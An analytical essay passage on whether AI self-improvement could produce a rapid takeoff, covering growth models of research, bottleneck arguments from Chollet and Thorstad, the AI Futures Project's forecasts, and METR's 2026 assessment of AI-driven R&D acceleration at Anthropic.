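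Neumann's defenders could say that the old curve did flatten and that reinforcement learning started a new one. Altman had said developers would improve models "in other ways", and they did. But reinforcement learning was already decades old, and developers only had to combine it with language models. If that counts as a new curve, starting one is easier than Neumann thought.

Rapid growth today is also compatible with a ceiling not very far above the current level. On a standard S-curve with a ceiling M, the growth rate at level S is the early growth rate multiplied by (1 − S/M). At 1% of the ceiling, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without one, and at 10% it is 10% slower. Measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to detect such small differences.

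### A simple growth model

Whether improvements shrink depends on two opposing effects, which economists represent with a simple model. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research an AI system can do with a fixed amount of computing, and let R be the total research effort. Then

growth rate of S = c × R^λ × S^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 2^0.75 ≈ 1.7 times as fast. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once S has quadrupled. Tadepalli mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data.

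As long as people do the research, better software doesn't add researchers. If AI systems do all of it on a fixed number of chips, R rises in proportion to S, and the formula becomes

growth rate of S = c × S^(λ − β)

with a new constant c. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The table uses λ = 0.75 and supposes that the first doubling of S takes 12 months.

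| β | λ/β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 10.1 months | 6 months | 5.2 years |
| 0.75 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.75 | 14.3 months | 24 months | 24.6 years |

In all three cases, AI does the research and the software gets about 1,000 times better, so a feedback loop alone doesn't produce an explosion.

The data don't show which row is closest to the truth. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. If the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Tadepalli estimates the corresponding ratio at 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52.

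The formula doesn't distinguish between old and new kinds of ideas. A better setting for a training program and a new theory of learning both raise S. The model could represent a limit on forming new rules only as a ceiling on S or as a share of the research that AI can't do.

### A ceiling on software

With the values in the table's top row, the formula sends S to infinity after about 6.3 years. That can't happen, so growth must stop somewhere, and the consequences depend heavily on where. If current methods can make software only eight times better than today's, AI systems will reach the limit after three doublings, or about two and a half years. If the limit is 1,000 times today's level, they will reach it after a little over five years.

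Neumann's case depends on the ceiling being below human intelligence. His only evidence for this is his argument about inference and the signs of a plateau he cites. A system could also greatly outperform the best people in nearly every field while confined to one framework, since most intellectual work doesn't involve changing frameworks.

People who take rapid takeoff seriously already include limits on progress in their models. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a sceptical Korea Times article by Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, mentions one such model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. They assume that returns fall as software approaches its limits, and still estimate a roughly 60% chance that fully automated AI research would compress three years of progress into one.

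### Research that only people can do

AI systems might instead be able to do most research tasks but still need people for some of them, such as proposing a new framework. Let h be the share of research time that only people can do, and suppose that AI does everything else s times faster. If the steps have to follow one another, then

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

For example, if a project takes 100 days and five of them require human work, AI can at best cut the other 95 to almost nothing. The project would still take five days, so it could go at most 20 times faster.

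| Share only people can do | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

These limits are lower than many forecasts of an explosion assume, but they don't rule out a rapid takeoff. If getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take ten years at the old pace, it would take six months with a speed-up of 20 and three years with a speed-up of 3.3. If it would take a century at the old pace, the same speed-ups would reduce that to five years and 30 years.

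The limits are also much higher if more of one kind of work can partly replace another. A laboratory with very cheap experiments, for instance, can manage with less judgement about which ones to run. Tadepalli's model measures this with a number σ between 0 and 1, and the highest possible speed-up of research effort is

h^(−1/(1 − σ))

When σ = 0, no replacement is possible and the limit is 1/h, as in the last column of the table. With his central value of 0.61, the limit rises from 20 to about 2,200 for a 5% share, and from 3.3 to about 22 for a 30% share. However, that value comes from a general model of AI automation, not from studies of how scientists find new frameworks. Critics of machine learning would say that no amount of routine research can replace a new idea, which would put σ close to 0 for this kind of work.

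The human share may also change. Tadepalli shows that growth can keep accelerating without full automation if the share shrinks fast enough. He estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Two doublings would reduce a 30% share to 12% and then to about 5%, which would raise the limit for sequential steps from 3.3 to about 20.

Acceleration also requires AI systems to do more research with the same chips, because otherwise the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values for the uncertain quantities, and both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns that this 49% is not the probability of an explosion. In another 37%, the human share shrank fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly, while the opposite happened in only 7%. His results suggest that efficiency is the more likely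 obstacle.

This doesn't refute Neumann, because the model assumes that the human share can shrink indefinitely. It ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, not by how new an idea they require. If AI could never do some fixed part of the work, the human share would stop shrinking once only that part was left. Research effort would stop growing soon afterwards, and progress would gradually slow as ideas got harder to find. Researchers would have to sort tasks by novelty as well as length to find out whether such a part exists.

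Training time can slow a takeoff however inventive the AI is. Chan and colleagues point out that a training run can take three months or more. If each generation needs a new run, there can be at most about four generations a year. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving a trained model, but nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

### Growth by recombination

AI research may also need fewer new frameworks than the critics suppose. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones. The number of pairs among n ideas is

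n(n − 1)/2

so 1,000 ideas make 499,500 pairs. If only one pair in 1,000 is useful, that adds about 500 ideas. The resulting 1,500 ideas make more than 1.1 million pairs, and so on. The number of possible combinations eventually grows faster than any fixed percentage a year. Weitzman concluded that the limit to growth may be people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, not the supply of ideas.

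The transformer, for example, combined a mechanism called attention with other components from earlier networks. AlphaEvolve's matrix method also combined existing elements. If enough progress in AI comes from such combinations, AI could advance far in a takeoff without a change of framework.

But someone still has to test the combinations. If each pair took an hour on one computing cluster, testing all 499,500 would take 57 years. A thousand clusters could do it in three weeks. A system with good judgement would skip most of the pairs, as DreamCoder's neural network skips most programs. Chan and colleagues report that limited computing power would probably prevent an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it isn't clear whether they have to.

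Ideas can also get harder to find even as recombination continues, because useful pairs may become a smaller share of all possible pairs. And a system that keeps only combinations that immediately score better may discard the beginnings of a new framework, as it might have discarded Copernicus's theory. So Weitzman's argument shows that growth is possible without a new framework, but not that recombination alone can lead to superintelligence.

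### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who later introduced the ARC puzzles, argued in "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017) that self-improvement will not lead to runaway growth in intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quoted the essay at length and answered it in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

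Chollet argues mainly that intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and a gifted child raised in the jungle would not become a scientist. He compares improving a brain alone to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs some experience of its environment but disputes that it must need a lot. If an AI system took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, the delay would hardly matter.

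Chollet also notes that people with very high IQs don't take over the world or solve most of the great problems. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same design, so the differences between people are a poor guide to what other designs could do. The cleverest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but that doesn't mean no human could reach the Moon.

The disagreement about who builds AI is more relevant to takeoff. No person can build an AI system alone, because it requires a civilisation's books, computers and institutions. Chollet concludes that no single AI will be able to build a better AI either. Yudkowsky's counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero that took three days to surpass everything people had discovered about Go.

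Go suits Yudkowsky's argument because it gives faster feedback than AI research, where researchers can test small changes quickly but must wait months for large training runs. A better reply to Chollet is that AI systems don't have to work alone. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. These systems could build on one another's results and on the whole human literature, as the agents behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof did on a smaller scale. Chollet's argument that intelligence belongs to civilisations would then apply to a large population of AI systems too.

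Chollet's last main argument is that bottlenecks keep self-improving systems from growing explosively. He says such systems are common, and gives armies, investments and science as examples. In the interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real, but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. By his account, science progresses at a roughly constant pace even though far more people work in it than before.

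Yudkowsky largely agrees about the recent pace of science, but blames the way people organise it. He answers Chollet's general claim, that such systems can't grow exponentially in practice, by pointing to the world economy, which has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks. This is a good reply to Chollet, but it is weaker evidence for an explosion, which requires the growth rate itself to rise. Both men can find examples because, in the growth model, the loop accelerates when λ exceeds β and slows when it doesn't.

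Yudkowsky also allows for bottlenecks. He guesses that researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster. By the formula for sequential steps, about 1.9% of the work would then not speed up at all. He also guesses that computers 1,000 times faster would speed up today's research by at most five times, which means that at least about 20% of the work would not speed up. He and Chollet therefore disagree mainly about the size of the bottlenecks, and neither had measurements of them in 2017.

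### Thorstad on growth

The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a conclusion close to Chollet's without denying that machines could become generally intelligent. His *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

- Sustained accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.
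- Good ideas get harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Resources and physical laws limit growth.
- Intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the computing power behind it.

There is strong evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. Having machines do the research would not replenish the easy ideas.

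But the growth model already includes this effect in β. An explosion requires the number and speed of AI researchers to grow fast enough to offset it, and the number and speed of human researchers could not grow that fast. The history of drugs and chips shows that β is greater than zero, but not that it is greater than λ for AI software.

Thorstad also warns against extending a trend too far. A model published in 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion. The philosopher David Chalmers, citing Alan Turing, suggested that more intelligent designers make proportionately more intelligent machines. Thorstad similarly objects that the early history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, is a poor guide to what happens after many rounds of improvement.

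His argument about computing power has held up less well. He cites studies of chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing brought only steady improvements in performance, and challenges his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon does. But it doesn't measure intelligence directly, and whether progress looks steady or exponential depends heavily on the scale. In chess, for example, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

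Thorstad's argument is most convincing against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. He accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten a process that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. AI that greatly outperforms the best people in nearly every field might need far less growth than the hypothesis he criticises involves.

None of his five reasons depends on whether machines can form new rules. A machine as imaginative as Einstein would still have to wait for experiments, and new ideas would still get steadily harder to find. Mukunda argues similarly in The Korea Times that bottlenecks limit progress more than intelligence does. He notes that the scientific laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went to plants that produced uranium and plutonium. This comparison applies better to making physical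 goods than to software, which developers can copy almost instantly.

### The claim that nobody can out-explain people

Some followers of Popper and Deutsch reject the idea of superintelligence for a different reason. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by one of them, describes people as "universal knowledge creators", able to create any knowledge that anyone could create. On this view, an AI could become universal too, but nothing can be more than universal, so no AI could be on a higher level than people.

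The comparison with computers shows why this doesn't rule out a takeoff. With enough time and memory, an early computer could run any program that a modern one can, but it would be much slower, and many tasks would take it longer than a human lifetime. Two minds could likewise be capable of the same explanations, though one might reach in a week what took the other a century. An AI could therefore far surpass people without having ideas they could never understand.

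According to the summary, speed doesn't limit the growth of knowledge. People don't use the full computing power of their brains, and their discoveries depend more on what they already know and which false ideas get in their way. This is plausible for a single thinker who is stuck, but a thousand independent attempts are more likely to include one that avoids the false idea. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which thousands of agents produced in a few days, suggests that the number and speed of researchers matter for some very hard problems.

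On this view, universality is also all or nothing. A system that can create some knowledge can create any, and one like AlphaGo creates none because its programmers supplied the knowledge. The recent mathematical proofs are hard to fit into this scheme. If they count as new knowledge, the systems that found them should already be universal, but their abilities are still very uneven. If they don't count, then a system can, without creating knowledge, solve problems that experts had failed to solve for decades, and universality isn't necessary for much of what people hope or fear AI will do.

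### A later but sharper takeoff

Even if current AI can't reach superintelligence, a takeoff could happen after people find a better approach. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that learns as the brain does, argues this in *Foom & Doom* (2025). He agrees with the critics that language models are missing something essential, and expects superintelligence to require a new paradigm, probably with a fairly simple learning algorithm at its core, similar to the one in the human brain. He thinks that once researchers have that algorithm working, very little further research may separate an unimpressive system from a superintelligent one.

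In terms of Neumann's curves, people would use their imagination once, to form the new framework and jump to a new curve, and AI would then move up that curve very quickly. A delay before the jump could make the rise steeper, because the chips and data centres built for language models would already exist. If the available computing power doubled every year, a paradigm that arrived five years later would start with 32 times as much. Researchers could also use language models to write code and run experiments for the new paradigm.

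Byrnes's forecast depends on the new algorithm being simple and working well soon after its discovery. The historical evidence is mixed. Neural networks existed for decades before they became the leading approach to AI, and the transformer needed years of engineering and far larger training runs before it produced today's chatbots. But AlphaGo Zero needed only days of training once its designers had the right method, though in a game with exact rules. A general learner would get slower and less reliable feedback, so the same rise in ability could take years.

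If Byrnes is right, a plateau in language models would be poor evidence against a rapid takeoff. Progress could look slow until shortly before the new approach began to work, and the time horizons and returns to research that people measure on current systems would be of little use in forecasting the next ones.

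## What forecasters assume, and what data on AI research show

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, still bases its forecast dates on current systems. It is best known for AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its newer forecasting model shows where a limit on machine learning's ability to form new rules would matter most.

### Research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. First, AI takes over all of a company's coding. Next, it catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", which means setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The group calls an AI at this stage a superhuman AI researcher, because it can do AI research without people. Finally, it improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or the gains run out.

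Research taste would include any ability to form new rules, but it also includes much more ordinary skills, such as knowing which of two settings to try first. The forecasters treat taste as one quantity, so their model can't represent a system that chooses routine experiments very well but can't come up with a new framework.

Research taste matters because experiments use scarce computing power. In August 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the best researcher gets about four times as much value from each experiment as a median one. A laboratory with instant coding but median taste would therefore need about four times as many experiments to learn as much as one with the best researcher's taste. Its coding speed would hardly help, because the supply of chips would still limit how many experiments it could run.

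If taste lags behind coding, the dates can move a long way. Suppose that AI takes over coding at the start of 2028 with the taste of a median researcher, and that the best researcher is three standard deviations better. An AI that gains two standard deviations a year catches up in mid-2029. At half a standard deviation a year, it catches up in 2034, and if its taste stops improving, the second stage never ends. (These numbers are invented. In the group's model, automated coding also speeds up the gain in taste.)

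The third stage also depends on taste. If taste improves fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or better coding. The table shows the effect, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

| Each doubling takes | Time for ten doublings | Place in the group's simulations of December 2025 |
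|---|---|---|
| 20% longer than the last | 13 years | Median case |
| As long as the last | 5 years | 38% of simulations were faster than this |
| 30% less time than the last | 1.6 years | 17% were at least about this fast |

These percentages use the values that Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought most likely. They leave out growth in the chip supply, which would make a real takeoff faster than the median case suggests.

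The least certain assumption is the rate at which taste improves. The group estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures. This is sensible if taste is a skill like the others, but AI's progress in those skills is a poor guide if taste needs a kind of thinking that current systems lack, as Neumann and Zahavy believe. The group admits that only some of its values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

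In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, found two limits of current AI systems especially plausible: they don't keep learning from experience as people do, and they need far more data than people. He wasn't sure that AI had to overcome either limit before it could speed up AI research dramatically. Once that happened, he expected the missing paradigm shifts to follow soon. Neumann expects AI to stall before any such shift.

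METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gets a later date while treating taste and coding as one skill. It criticizes the AI Futures model as too sensitive to one value, which controls whether METR's time horizon grows faster than exponentially. Changing that value could move the end of the first stage from 2028 to 2049.

Forecast dates also depend on the wording of the question. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every possible task, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. A machine that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. A survey median is therefore weak evidence about whether current methods are missing something.

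### How the dates have moved

The group's forecasts have moved by more than a year in both directions. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the forecast behind AI 2027. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this first stage from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that AI would no longer need human coders at an uplift of 20. The number of doublings left was then

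log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25

At five months each, these take about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The calculation covers only coding, so a critic could accept all its numbers and still deny that AI will acquire taste.

The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. They assumed in both forecasts that nobody would substantially slow development on purpose. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

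They reached the new dates in several ways.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace |
| Extend staff's estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 | Growth is exponential and the estimates are right |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 | The trend continues |
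| Extend the speed-up from each gain in capability | July or December 2027 | Each gain adds more than the last |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match the latest speed-up | February 2027 | AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast |

Most of these methods rely on data from one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. An error in the data would affect several of them at once. The earliest date also depends on AI already having a good deal of taste. In the median run behind that date, AI matched a median human researcher in September 2026. That level of taste comes from fitting the model to the recent speed-up, so it isn't independent evidence that AI has any taste.

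Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that the speed-up surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their forecasts had given it a probability below 4%. They are right to change their minds after such a large miss, but the miss is also a reason not to put much trust in the next set of dates.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reads the same evidence more cautiously. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had come close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

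### METR's weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) influenced the forecasters most. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

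METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

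The result depends heavily on the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Benchmarks also favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) mentions this among METR's caveats, along with the possibility that progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. An index built on such tasks would reveal little about whether AI has the ability that Larson and Zahavy say it lacks.

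METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. On a multiplicative scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. METR saw far more than the public, though Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Even so, METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure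 how to interpret much of the evidence.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

If METR is right, progress at a leading company can double while people still supply the most important ideas. That would count against the view that AI will have little effect on AI research until it can invent. It wouldn't refute Neumann, who has always accepted that AI could help engineers move along the present curve, but would expect the acceleration to fade as that curve flattens. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed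 several times during the work and it isn't confident in its conclusion.

### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The figure is self-reported, and Claude models made the ratings it is based on.

Anthropic's public risk report in August had described a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The two statements are compatible, because if Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly and the rest had gone at the old speed, research would have been only 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Any further gain has to come from AI helping people with the other 74%.

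However, the public wording hid how close the estimate was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version of the August report was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

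thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects, based on Anthropic's data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Forecasts that extrapolate the rise from under 1% to 26% depend heavily on the curve used. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 100% in February 2028, while an S-curve through the same two points reaches 95% in March 2027.

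Both curves assume that the last tasks will be like the earlier ones, but AI may have taken over the easier kinds of work first. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic said in its June essay "When AI builds itself" that Claude could match or surpass people at writing code and running experiments, while research taste was the one thing that still clearly belonged to people. If AI never acquires research taste, Claude's share will level off below 100%, and two data points are too few to show where.

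Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company as much. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

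Still, the difference between 12 and 2 would be informative if both numbers were right. By the formula for research in which the steps follow one another, a process with a share h that doesn't speed up at all would satisfy

1 / (h + (1 − h)/12) = 2, so h = 5/11 ≈ 45%

Nearly half of the process would then be something AI hadn't sped up, such as waiting for experiments or deciding what to do next. The difference matters because more chips would shorten the waiting but wouldn't improve the decisions. The figures that Anthropic has allowed METR to publish don't separate the two.

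Other companies describe a similar change. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which does well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims for an AI researcher by March 2028. *2027*, a post on the personal blog therandomarchivist, reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin spoke in October of "starting to get onto that RSI (recursive self-improvement) treadmill", and that in November OpenAI rated its newest model "High" for AI self-improvement. These are companies' statements about their own products, and an AI that does well-defined tasks still relies on someone else to choose them.

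### Tests of research judgement

Researchers have begun to test taste directly. In August the AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" on research taste. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves in response. But the tasks had verifiable answers. Predicting which of several experiments will work best is part of taste, and a model can practise it by reinforcement learning. Taste also includes recognizing that everyone has been asking the wrong question, which is much harder to turn into a test with an answer key.

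TASTE, the AI Safety Taste Evaluation from researchers at Anthropic, scores a model by how often it agrees with experienced researchers' preferences between research proposals. Experts often disagree, so the benchmark concentrates on cases where they agree. That makes the scoring fairer, but it removes the proposals that divide experts, as Copernicus's theory did for decades, so a model could get a perfect score by learning the current consensus.

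Another test is to let AI do the research and have experts judge the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) describes two such cases. The agents did the engineering, but the people who did the original research rejected both of the agents' papers. Critics would predict this if AI's research taste lags behind its coding. Two cases can't establish a limit, though, and developers have released stronger models since.

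Such studies will need to be repeated often. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising quickly and getting harder to measure. Kokotajlo had predicted part of this measurement problem in December 2025. Building longer tasks and paying skilled people to do them for comparison costs far more, so he worried that METR would have to stop measuring time horizons by 2027.

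### Results that would change the forecasts

Kokotajlo wrote down in advance some of what would change his mind. He would move his forecast earlier if revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and later if it grew twofold or less. He also wanted reliable measurements of coding uplift over time, and evidence on whether AI systems keep improving, as people do, when they have more time for a task. None of this evidence would distinguish an AI that forms new rules from one that applies familiar methods very fast.

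A better test would compare the pace of progress with the share of research that AI leads. If Claude's share kept rising while progress at Anthropic fell back towards its old rate, either a shortage of chips or something AI can't do would be holding research back. Researchers could tell which by giving the project more computing power. If progress didn't speed up again, forecasters who expect a takeoff in 2027 should choose a later date. They should also do so if AI's scores on tests of research taste levelled off near the median researcher's while its coding kept improving.

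Critics should change their minds if an AI system chose a research direction that a laboratory's best people had missed or rejected, and that direction led to a training method that other laboratories adopted. A company could run a controlled trial without waiting for such a success. It would divide its computing power for experiments equally between projects chosen by AI and projects chosen by its best researchers, hide from the judges who had chosen each project, and compare the results after six months. If the AI's projects did as well overall but never introduced a new kind of method, forecasters would have to treat choosing good projects and introducing new kinds of method as separate skills, and predict a date for each.

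A deliberate slowdown could prevent any of these results from settling the matter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down in September, partly because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei has since published a second essay on pacing development and what he thinks legislation needs to include. The AI Futures forecast applies only if neither companies nor governments slow development substantially. If they do, 2027 could end without a superhuman AI researcher and the forecast would not have failed.
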